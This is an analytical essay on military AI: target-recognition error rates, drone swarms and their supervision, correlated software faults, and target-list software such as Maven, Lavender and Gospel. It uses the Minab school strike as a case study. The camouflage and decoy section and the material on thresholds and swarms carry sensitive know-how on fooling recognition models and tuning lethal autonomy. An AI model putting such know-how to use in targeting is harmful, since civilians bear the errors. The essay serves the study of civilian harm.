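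Operators can set a stricter threshold, but the drone will then miss more real targets. If detection fell to 60% and false alarms to 0.1%, about six of every seven alerts would be right, but the drone would overlook four of the ten military vehicles. A commander may be reluctant to accept this, because a cheap drone that finds nothing is lost anyway, and if it attacks the wrong vehicle, the people inside suffer most of the harm. Choosing the threshold therefore also means deciding how much risk to put on civilians, even if the person setting it sees it as a technical matter.

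Long searches add to the problem because the model examines each scene many times. If every look carried an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 100 looks would produce at least one false alarm 63% of the time. The real figure could be much lower, because successive video frames are far from independent and designers can require a match to persist over several of them, but the risk still grows with the length of the search.

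A human observer with the same error rates would also produce 9 correct alerts out of 19. People can draw on context, such as whether a truck is parked outside a shop, but the misidentifications behind many deaths in the air war against the Islamic State show that they often use it badly. To tell whether people or drones do better, researchers would need false-alarm rates for both searching the same area, which Kokhanovskyy's test did not provide.

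### Unfamiliar places, camouflage and decoys

The 1% in the example is also less stable than it looks. Image models often lose accuracy quickly when conditions differ from those in their training data, even in ways a person would consider irrelevant. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, call this brittleness. As an illustration rather than a measured result, they describe a model that learned in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They add that developers who keep adjusting a model for one test area can make it worse in other places, including places that were in its original training data.

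A modest loss of accuracy can matter a lot when targets are rare. If false alarms rose from 1% to 5% in a new region, only about 15% of alerts would be correct for the drone looking for 10 military vehicles among 1,000 objects. This might go unnoticed, because a drone without a video link sends back no record of what it attacked.

Front-line experience suggests that software can fail even at the easier task of locking on to a target. A Ukrainian drone commander who goes by "Michael" tested such software and found that it worked only when the target stood out from its background, according to Euromaidan Press' summary of reporting by *Forbes*. The drones that passed Ukraine's official test in September 2026 may well do better, but they had to find one vehicle on a test course. A drone searching a city has to reject thousands of objects that resemble its target.

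Opponents also have an incentive to make recognition harder. Tom's Hardware reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, and have put up about 240 miles of anti-drone netting. The sheeting is meant to lower the detection rate by breaking up the outline the model learned. But if the drone keeps searching after it fails to recognise a tank, it may attack another object that scores above the threshold, perhaps somewhere with more people around.

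Decoys work the other way, by giving the model something that fits the profile but has no military value. If a dummy rocket launcher draws a drone into an empty field, the defender has succeeded, and the attacker has struck something that matched the profile but wasn't what they intended to hit. Placing the dummy near houses would put civilians at risk even though the weapon was working as designed.

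Camouflage may eventually lead an army to widen its drones' target profile. If enemy soldiers start moving supplies in ordinary vans because the drones recognise military trucks, the army will be tempted to add vans to the profile. Each such change would let the drones find more real targets, but many more civilians would also match the profile.

### Where a profile can match intent

Defenders of autonomous weapons can accept all these problems and reply that commanders should choose the place and the class of target carefully. The table supports this reply, since the same model is wrong more than half the time in one area but right 99% of the time in an area where half the objects are real targets.

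Trumbull describes a hypothetical drone that attacks armoured vehicles. In tests it recognises 99% of them, but it mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. In a town with 10 armoured vehicles and 100 buses, it would identify about 10 of each as armoured vehicles. The flaw would not matter in a desert without buses.

Trumbull suggests that the commander could fly the drone at night, keep it at least 500 feet from schools, where buses are usually parked, and use a smaller warhead in towns. Staying away from schools keeps most buses out of the drone's view, which raises *s*. Flying at night leaves the drone just as likely to mistake a bus for an armoured vehicle, but raises *e* because the bus will probably be empty. He also points out that the law of armed conflict requires reasonable judgements made in good faith, not certainty.

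Machine learning is also easier to put on drones when the task is predictable and specific, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025).

Air-defence radars are close to ideal targets for a profile. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the late 1980s, homes in on radar signals. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who are critical of newer AI weapons, call this older type predictable because its tracking functions are simple. A radar signal also indicates that the target is in use, which a picture often cannot. An air-defence radar that is transmitting is probably helping to defend the airspace at that moment, which is why the commander wants to destroy it. If the crew switches it off, the weapon may find nothing, but that is a far less serious failure than hitting a bus. The profile still does not protect people in a clinic next to the radar.

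Warships on the open sea offer some of the same advantages. They are large and distinctive, few civilians are nearby, and little on the water could be confused with a frigate by a model. But cargo ships and ferries use the same routes, so tight limits on area and time still matter.

Those limits conflict with one of the main reasons for using an autonomous weapon. Trumbull lists the ability to find targets whose location the operator does not know at launch as one of its advantages. The less the operator knows, the larger the search area has to be, and the more civilian objects the drone will pass over. An operator who knows exactly where an air-defence battery is could often send an ordinary guided weapon to its coordinates. A target profile is easiest to justify between these extremes, for instance against a radar that moves every few hours within a district that civilians have left. It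 is much harder to justify for a drone that follows a public road in search of trucks.

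## Giving one order to many drones

With a single autonomous attack drone, one person's description of a target usually leads to at most one attack. A swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide tasks among themselves under one order, so the same description can lead to dozens of attacks. The person giving the order also decides less about each attack, because software chooses which drone attacks which target, when, and with what weapon.

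### From one order to several attacks

A person sets a goal, an area and some limits, such as a deadline or a place the drones must not enter. The drones spread out and share what their sensors detect to build a common list of tasks. Software then matches drones to tasks. In one common method, each drone calculates a bid for each task from factors such as distance and battery charge, and the best bids win. In other swarms, every drone follows the same simple rules and reacts to its neighbours, without bidding. If a drone crashes or finds something new, the group divides the work again.

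The person giving the order may never assign a task to a particular machine. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes a system in which the user marks on a touchscreen where ground robots should concentrate. Software turns the gesture into a target distribution, roughly a map of what share of the swarm should be in each place, and each robot works towards it.

Suppose an officer orders three drones to destroy the mortars in a small area and to watch the road into it. They find two mortars, one beside a farmhouse and one in a wood. Drones A and B carry small charges and drone C carries a large one. Each drone's bid for a task is the number of minutes it would need to get there (the numbers are invented).

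| Bid in minutes | Mortar by the farmhouse | Mortar in the wood | Watching the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A (small charge) | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Drone B (small charge) | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Drone C (large charge) | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The software chooses the plan with the lowest total flying time. It sends A to the farmhouse, C to the wood and B to the road, for a total of 8 minutes. Then A has to make a detour, which raises its bid for the farmhouse from 2 minutes to 7. Keeping the plan would now take 13 minutes, but swapping A and C would take 12. The software swaps them, and C's large charge explodes beside the farmhouse.

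Nobody chose this pairing of drones and targets. The officer ordered an attack on the mortars, and an engineer, perhaps years earlier, had chosen a rule that saves flying time. Under another reasonable rule, which always accepts the lowest bid first, A would have kept the farmhouse. Both mortars were real targets and the drones hit both, so any failure is in *e*, the factor for side effects. The officer could have prevented it by forbidding large charges near houses, but only if she had thought to do so before launch.

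### Many drones at once

In much of what journalists call swarming, the drones do not divide the work among themselves. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls a hundred drones on pre-programmed routes a large salvo rather than a swarm. Drones can also follow synchronised plans without communicating, which may look like swarming from the ground. By this standard, Russia's raids with hundreds of Shahed long-range attack drones are not swarms, because there is no public evidence that the drones redistribute targets in flight. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, which sent 117 FPV drones against Russian air bases in June 2025, was not a swarm either, because its coordination came from eighteen months of human planning.

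Using many drones therefore doesn't by itself move outcomes further from human intent. If people chose a route and an aim point for every drone in a salvo, each strike is about as close to their intent as a strike with any other guided weapon.

Some weapons fall in between. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* gives the example of Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, which entered service more than 20 years ago. In a salvo, the first missile attacks the highest-priority target, the second attacks the next, and so on. Russia's V2U drones use a similar system, but they recognise each drone's place in the queue by the colour of its wings. If a drone sees the one ahead of it miss, it takes over that target.

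Armed forces want coordination because it wastes fewer weapons. A Times of Israel article reprinted by UAS Vision cites a 2018 US military simulation in which 800 drones working as a swarm destroyed more targets in two hours than 1,000 drones acting independently.

### Swarms in combat and in trials

Israel used small groups of quadcopters over Gaza in May 2021. Zachary Kallenborn, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, calls this the first combat use of a true swarm but says little is known about it. The Israeli drone expert Tal Inbar was less sure it was the first. According to StrategyPage (2021), one operator could direct dozens of quadcopters. Each monitored its own area, and when the system detected a rocket or mortar launch, other aircraft or ground units attacked the source. The company commander reported more than 30 sorties. The swarm was closer to a decision-support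 system than to an autonomous weapon in this role, because it found targets for other forces to attack.

Ukraine has gone further, using small groups of drones that drop bombs themselves. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on software from the company Swarmer. A typical group has one scout and two bombers. It needs a crew of three (a planner, a navigator and an operator) instead of the nine a conventional operation would need. One officer said his unit had used the system more than 100 times. Other units had flown up to eight drones together, and tests had used up to 25.

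Accounts differ on whether the operator sees the targets before ordering an attack. In Cherevko's summary, the operator sets a search area and tells the drones to attack once they have located the target, which the scout then identifies. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, which draws on the same report, describes an operator who orders strikes on targets marked in the scout's video. A person is still selecting the targets if the operator sees and approves each one, but if the operator approves only an area, the group is an autonomous weapon. Swarmer's US chief executive, Alex Fink, favours keeping people in charge. In *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*, a May 2026 AFP report in The Standard, he says the technology cannot yet be trusted to judge which targets are valid.

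Even with that approval, the software determines when each bomber attacks, based on distance, battery charge and remaining munitions. Each bomber can carry up to 25 small bombs, and the bombers keep attacking until the software recognises that the target is destroyed. If it fails to recognise a wrecked vehicle as a wreck, the bombers will drop more bombs on it than anyone intended, perhaps while medics are trying to reach the crew. The operator can call off the mission but can transmit to the drones only once a minute, to limit enemy interference. A civilian walking at an ordinary pace could cover about 80 metres between transmissions.

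Other Ukrainian systems leave more to people. Sine Engineering's Pasika lets FPV drones navigate to an area on their own and circle there until someone tells them to strike targets the operator has identified. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a cargo system in which the operator marks an area on a map, software plans routes that avoid collisions, and the operator flies each drone by hand in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. These systems control drones as a group, but the drones share little or none of the decision-making, as they would in a true swarm. The British Army also experimented with an eight-drone swarm for eight weeks, according to Dstl, the UK defence ministry's research laboratory.

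The US Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced up to $100 million for software that translates a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for many kinds of vehicle. The software must also revise its plan during the mission, and Breaking Defense (2026) points out that it must do so without asking for new instructions, because jamming may have cut communications. The Pentagon was reporting progress by 19 November 2026. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) quotes an official as saying the program puts the operator "at the center of autonomous operations".

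Two of the selected bids included an open-source OpenAI model. *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a syndicated Bloomberg report, cites unnamed sources who said the model would only translate spoken commands, with no role in operating the swarm or in targeting. But translation can affect targeting. If a commander says "keep well clear of the hospital", some part of the system has to work out which building is the hospital and how many metres "well clear" means.

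In a related effort called Swarm Forge, the Pentagon is seeking groups of at least four drones. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026), the solicitation calls for "minimal operator intervention" but also "meaningful human command". It also calls for drones that can adjust their confidence thresholds and types of target during a mission. Since a lower threshold means more false alarms, the risk to civilians could change after the commander has approved the attack.

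Sceptics think swarms get too much attention. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company develops autonomy for drones, told AFP that swarms are "totally overhyped" because they make a good science-fiction story. He has a commercial interest in other kinds of autonomy, but people with different interests say similar things. The head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre said in May 2026 that swarms were still in testing, and Militarnyi judged in August that neither side was using them at scale. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches high-stakes AI drone swarm challenge* describes the difficulty of coordinating dozens of machines under jamming, with limited bandwidth. Swarm drones also cost more. By contrast, Weber (2023) argues in *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence* that armed forces and manufacturers play down the dangers.

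The sceptics seem right about the present. A group of three drones bombing a trench falls far short of hundreds dividing up a city. Their case is weaker for the next few years, because armies are paying for the missing parts.

### How many machines one person can supervise

The most ambitious field evidence comes from OFFSET, a five-year programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which teams sent ground and aerial robots into mock city districts. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied one team's "swarm commander" during the final exercise. The commander used a virtual-reality display to pick from prepared "plays", adjusting each one before sending it to many vehicles.

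Adams explains the measurements in the Oregon State University interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?* The exercise involved more than 100 vehicles, and she collected data over about ten days. Every ten minutes during a deployment, the commander rated their workload, stress or fatigue, while body sensors fed an algorithm that estimated overall workload from five components. The estimate often crossed the overload threshold, for instance when strong winds caused trouble, but typically for only three to five minutes at a time. The commanders still completed their missions and said they had never felt unable to continue.

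This is good evidence that one person can keep such a mission running, but weaker evidence that they control what each machine does, because a commander could complete a mission without noticing that one robot had gone to the wrong house. Workload rose while the commander was adjusting a play and dropped once the play was sent. Launching a prepared plan barely changed workload because someone had already made the decisions. A low workload during an attack may mean that the person had thought everything through beforehand, or that they had little involvement in the attack.

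The "single human" also had a lot of help. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another OFFSET team divided the work among a swarm commander, a swarm operator, a swarm health engineer, a field operations officer and support staff. The commander set the objectives and plan, and the operator turned them into tactics for the swarm.

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports laboratory studies in which people watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to report its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7. In the first study, 16 people watched swarms of 4 to 20 drones that grew or shrank by two between clips. In the second, 18 people watched swarms of 8 to 24 drones that changed by up to 16.

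Small changes in swarm size made little difference to accuracy, but workload tended to stay higher after a swarm shrank than when its size had been constant. When the size changed by eight drones, accuracy fell after every increase and improved after every decrease. One participant said that going from few drones to many "increased my stress and decreased performance". These effects matter because real swarms change size as drones crash or join, but they were modest. The participants were recruited from an online platform and were not trained operators. Software could also often report a lost drone automatically.

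Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots a person can supervise at a required level of performance. Hunt and colleagues stress that this number depends on the task and has no universal limit. Watching for trouble takes much less time than judging targets. If 100 drones each find one possible target within ten minutes, one operator has an average of six seconds to judge each.

### When every drone has the same flaw

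Suppose each of 100 drones has a 2% chance of attacking the wrong thing. If their errors are independent, about two will do so on an average mission. Suppose instead that all the errors come from one flaw in their shared software, which shows up on one mission in 50. On that mission, perhaps because low sun makes farm trailers look like rocket launchers, all 100 drones attack the wrong thing.

| 100 drones, each with a 2% chance of error | Independent errors | One shared flaw |
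|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors per mission | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of no errors | 13% | 98% |
| Chance of 10 or more errors | about 1 in 30,000 | 2% |
| Chance that all 100 err | practically zero | 2% |

A shared flaw and independent errors have the same average, but with the shared flaw the worst case is a massacre. The shared flaw is also harder to find. An army that runs 20 full trial missions has a 67% chance of seeing no errors from it, whereas independent errors would almost certainly appear in the first few missions.

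Real swarms will usually fall between these extremes. If *n* drones each err with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two drones' errors is *ρ*, the standard deviation of the number of errors is

**√(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ))**

For the 100 drones, this is 1.4 when *ρ* is 0 and 14 when *ρ* is 1. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to 4.6, more than three times its value at zero correlation.

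Sharing information between drones can reduce errors, but only to the extent that the drones' errors are independent. Suppose two drones must both recognise a launcher before either attacks. If each is wrong 2% of the time, independently of the other, both would be wrong together in only one case in 2,500. If they share a flaw, the second drone makes the same mistake as the first, and the operator sees what looks like confirmation.

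Coordination can also spread a fault from one drone to others. If a V2U loses sight of the drone ahead of it, it may move ahead of its place in line and take the drones following it along. In an early version of Swarmer's system, the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. Kallenborn adds that an enemy who disrupts or manipulates communication between drones may be able to do the same to the whole swarm.

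Swarm Forge calls for decentralised control so that the other drones can continue if one is lost, but this does not protect against a mistake shared by every drone. The project's requirement to combine drones and autonomy software from several suppliers could help more, if the suppliers trained their recognition models separately. However, all the drones would still receive the same order, so a wrongly drawn boundary would mislead them all.

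Drones do not have to form a true swarm to share faults. A hundred drones that never communicate but run the same recognition model can all make the same mistake under the same low sun. The doubts about coordination therefore do little to reduce the concern about shared faults.

### Commander's intent for machines

Military commanders already state their intent in orders and trust subordinates to work out the details. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group when the prize challenge opened, wants people to command machines "the way they already command", in plain language that covers effects, constraints, timing and priorities.

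Lacey (2026) goes much further in *Humanity's Last Order*, predicting that AI will entirely control the decisive early battles of future wars once it can match people at every cognitive task. He thinks any country that keeps humans in or on the loop will lose. People would contribute a deep understanding of war and state clearly what they want. Commanders have never chosen every target themselves, so on this view delegating to software extends what they have always done.

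A statement of intent leaves out most of its limits. A captain who orders a platoon to let nothing cross a bridge tonight doesn't add "except a bus full of refugees", because she expects her sergeant to know that. He knows it from growing up among people, from training and from working with her. If he is unsure, he may hold fire or send someone to ask. A drone with a target profile for vehicles has none of this background or judgment, and will attack the bus unless someone specified the exception.

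Language models weaken that objection because they have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and many would infer that the captain did not mean the bus. But The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that defence officials think generative AI should only translate commands, not control the drones' behaviour. This is a sensible precaution against erratic behaviour in flight, but it means that the part of the system most likely to infer an unstated limit runs before launch, when nobody knows a bus will be there.

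Soldiers also misread orders, panic, and sometimes kill people their commander wanted to protect. But soldiers differ from one another, so if a hundred of them receive a badly worded order, a few may question it or refuse, while a hundred copies of one program will probably all interpret it the same way.

Armies could measure how well software infers unstated limits. They could give the same incomplete orders to junior officers and to the software, put both through simulated surprises, and ask the commander afterwards which actions went beyond what the order meant. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators in the prize challenge are weighing whether the software reduces the operator's workload and works with different vehicles. Neither criterion tests whether the software infers unstated limits, so software that does well on both could still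 send the drones after the bus.

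## Building target lists with software

An autonomous drone or swarm starts from a description of what to attack, whereas most long-range strikes start from a list of specific places, each of which people approve before launch. Whether such a strike matches intent depends heavily on *r*, the chance that the target record is right. Armed forces now use decision-support software to help build these lists, mainly because it is much faster than people.

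### From raw data to an approved strike

The best-known example is the US military's Maven Smart System. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017, when its analysts had far more drone footage than they could watch. According to Democracy Now!, Google, an early partner, pulled out after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter opposing the work. The data company Palantir took over.

Suppose US forces are looking for a mobile rocket launcher. Maven takes in satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, then fuses them by working out which pieces of data concern the same thing. For example, it may match a satellite image of a long vehicle under some trees with a military radio signal that an antenna picked up there an hour earlier. A recognition model then classifies the vehicle as a launcher. The software ranks the launcher against other possible targets and recommends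 a weapon. Military Times reports that Maven does all this in close to real time.

People then review the result. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) describes the usual American process, in which staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves it. The software also helps assess the damage after the strike.

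Many targets never go through the recognition step, because they are already on file. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of potential targets in other countries. Each has a number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. For a fixed site such as a naval base, the software may take the classification from the database, so the classification is only as accurate as the last person's update.

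When mistakes tend to overstate a site's importance, ranking gives the top of the list a larger share of errors than the list as a whole, even though it adds no new targets. For example, a storehouse will rise towards the top if an old record wrongly describes it as a headquarters.

Accounts differ on how much of this work is done by Claude, the Anthropic language model that Maven uses. Military Times reports that Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. According to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

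### Accuracy, staff and speed

In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven's recognition models identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. The models' accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Recognition software has improved since then, so these figures are a poor guide to Maven's current accuracy.

An army can still have good reasons to use the less accurate method. Suppose 100 launchers appear in a week's imagery, and analysts have time to view only a tenth of it. At 84% accuracy, they will find about 8 launchers, while software that scans all of it at 60% accuracy will find 60. The software will also raise more false alarms, which someone has to sort through.

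Confidence scores do not reliably separate correct results from incorrect ones. In 2021 an American general described an experimental Air Force targeting system that was right only about 25% of the time in real conditions, although its confidence ratings were 90%. He blamed the training data. Staff who checked only the low-scoring results would have missed most of the errors.

Emelia Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported in 2024 that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used Maven in exercises to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps used about 20 people, while the cell in Iraq had about 2,000. The corps also aimed to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

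The comparison is good evidence that software can replace a lot of clerical work, such as copying coordinates from one system to another. It does not show that 20 people can check as many targets as 2,000 could. Some of the 1,980 people no longer needed might have caught errors in the records.

The war against Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, tested this speed in combat. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to The Washington Post, they had hit 5,500 by 11 March, an average of about 460 a day. Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that Maven helped people choose the weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that people would always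 make the final decisions on what to shoot.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day, US forces hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. It was a Saturday, a school day there. When staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran, they began phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. Many families were still on their way, or waiting outside, when the missiles struck.

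Officials told Bloomberg that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school, according to the Hindustan Times. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) could not establish how many munitions hit the building, but found from satellite images that the attack struck at least five buildings in the compound.

The research group Airwars (2026) has the most reliable count of the dead, because its researchers looked for independent evidence of each death. It has identified at least 157 people by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and Associated Press reports that its upper estimate is 168. In April the Minab county prosecutor put the total at 156, including 120 students and a six-month-old fetus, and said this replaced an earlier figure of 168. Iranian state media gave higher figures, including the 175 that The Washington Post reported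 in March and the 168 children and 14 adults that CNN reported in July.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials said in October that the investigation had been nearly complete for months. President Trump has said he does not think the United States was responsible. Without the published inquiry, this account relies mostly on unnamed officials who spoke to journalists, and some of those officials may have wanted to protect their own agencies.

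### An old record and a short deadline

The school building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that by 2016 a wall separated it from the base and it had its own entrances, and that by 2017 it had an outdoor play area. Reuters found that the school also had a website.

The American target record did not reflect these changes. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. But nobody had connected that tool to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times after that without correcting the record. The database's replacement is years behind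 schedule.

American priorities may partly explain why the record was neglected. The New York Times reports that the DIA historically focused less on Iran's navy than on Iranian missiles and countries such as China and North Korea. Entries for minor naval sites could therefore go years without careful review before a war made all the sites possible targets at once.

Officials told Bloomberg that talks with Iran collapsed shortly before the war, leaving only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets. The New Indian Express reports that intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders reviewed each target. Confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout.

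If five reviewers each independently caught four out of five bad records, only about one bad record in 3,000 would get past them all. But the reviewers at Minab all relied on the same classification, so their checks were not independent. A lawyer who asks whether a naval base is a lawful target will correctly answer yes, but that does not establish that the building is part of a naval base. More reviewers would have helped only if at least one of them had checked what the building was without relying on that classification.

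Most of the people most likely to do that were gone. Bloomberg reported that the civilian-harm team at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had shrunk from ten people to one, and that nobody from the team reviewed the site. The Pentagon had also cut back its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the center's work on updating the no-strike lists, which cover schools, hospitals and other protected places and which the Pentagon already knew were out of date.

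Software seems to have made the problem worse by giving people a reason not to check the records themselves. According to Bloomberg's sources, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", implying that the military is.

*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN) reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab) adds that the warnings were part of the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets.

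Both accounts can be true. A warning that a record is old is different from a warning that the building is a school, and staff may have expected Maven to warn them about the school. If hundreds of entries carried the same alert about their age, the alert would have given reviewers little reason to look at this one first. But commanders would then also have known they were approving many targets without current information, which is harder to excuse than trusting a machine too much.

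Some details remain uncertain. One person told The Washington Post that the target list described the building as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether the school had been mistaken for it. Most later accounts say that staff had correctly classified the building as a military facility years earlier and never updated the classification. All these accounts place the main failure before launch, in the formula's *r* or *s*, and none attributes it to the missiles' guidance.

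Most officials say the school itself was an aim point. If so, the missiles' accuracy made its destruction nearly certain. A less accurate missile aimed at the base could also have hit the school, which Military Times puts less than 100 yards from the base.

### People or software

Several people with experience of military AI blame humans for the strike on a school in Iran. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former officials point to analysts who missed changes in satellite images and overlooked public information about the school. The article argues that AI would probably not have made this error, since it can take in far more information than a human-led process, and that an internet search might have prevented the strike. Lawfare also faults the Defense Department, not the use of AI in targeting. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project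 Maven in its early years, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

The evidence supports them on the origin of the error. People misclassified the site, or failed to update its classification, long before Maven existed in its present form. The United States had also been planning for a war with Iran for decades, and a former senior defence official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site, but Maven could simply have passed on what the database contained.

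They are less convincing on why nobody caught the error. Without software, the commander would have needed a much larger staff to prepare 1,000 targets in a few days, or would have had to attack fewer. If an analyst took four hours to check a target against recent images and public sources, checking 1,000 targets would take 4,000 hours, a full week's work for 100 people. Software that prepares the list in an afternoon does not shorten this work unless it also checks the targets, but it allows the commander to attack without the checks.

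US forces might have hit the school even without AI. By the American account, a wrong location also led to the embassy bombing in Belgrade, when planners had no AI speeding up their work. The Pentagon could help settle the matter by publishing who looked at the record, when, and what Maven showed them. Without that information, the reported findings justify saying that reliance on AI contributed to the strike, but not that the strike would have been avoided without it.

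### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, raised similar questions about two other systems, Gospel and Lavender. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, according to the journalists who revealed it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) treats Israel's digital tools in Gaza as part of a wider category of automated systems, only some of which use AI.

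Israel had adopted such tools because it was short of targets. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said the military had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas a machine produced 100 a day during the May 2021 war. He added that the military attacked about half of them.

The main source on Lavender is an investigation by Yuval Abraham, which the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that in the first weeks of the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers had checked a sample of a few hundred by hand and found the system right about 90% of the time, and the military then approved its wide use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. Sources also said commanders allowed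 the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants in the sense the system was meant to detect. Being on the list did not always lead to an attack, so this figure is not an estimate of how many people Israel killed by mistake. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. A check that only confirms someone's sex would not remove men whom the software has wrongly marked.

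*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) uses the reported deployment of Lavender to separate three stages at which attackers should verify a target. They decide what makes someone a lawful target (legal qualification), whether a particular person meets that standard (classification), and where that person is (identification and location). The 10% figure concerns only classification. If officers defined membership of Hamas too broadly, for instance by including civil servants, the software could be right by their definition and still mark people whom the law protects. The figure also leaves out mistakes about location. A second system, called Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home. The strike could kill his family and miss him if he left again before the bomb fell.

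The Israeli military denied that it uses an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently before an attack.

Later reporting also differs from Abraham's account but does not clear the military. In December 2024 The Washington Post described Lavender as a machine-learning tool that produced a percentage score, which contradicts the official denial. But the newspaper reported that an officer had to sign off on recommendations. Before the war, the rules required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a Lavender prediction, and the military reduced this to one when the war began. The military told the newspaper that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to bystanders.

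A rule requiring one human source is hard to reconcile with a 20-second check, unless other staff had found the source earlier or some units ignored the rule. Both explanations are plausible in a large army at war. The accounts agree that software greatly increased the supply of targets and that the military relaxed its checks at about the same time. People ordered the looser checks and set the number of civilian deaths they would accept. Under the formula, a strike that kills 15 neighbours still counts as matching intent if it falls within that limit.

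### Fewer errors and more strikes

Supporters of these systems often compare error rates. In an invented example, a staff working by hand approves 10 strikes a day, and 5% of them hit the wrong target. Software reduces the error rate to 2%, but the commander now orders 100 strikes a day. Strikes on the wrong target rise from an average of one every two days to two a day.

| | Strikes a day | Share that are wrong | Wrong strikes a day |
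|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| With software, same number of strikes | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |
| With software, 25 strikes | 25 | 2% | 0.5 |
| With software, 100 strikes | 100 | 2% | 2 |

Each strike is now more likely to match the commander's intent, but there are four times as many wrong strikes. Wrong strikes increase whenever the number of strikes grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls. The error rate falls by a factor of 2.5 in this case, so above 25 strikes a day there are more wrong strikes than before. To keep wrong strikes at 0.5 a day while ordering 100 strikes, the commander would need an error rate of 0.5%.

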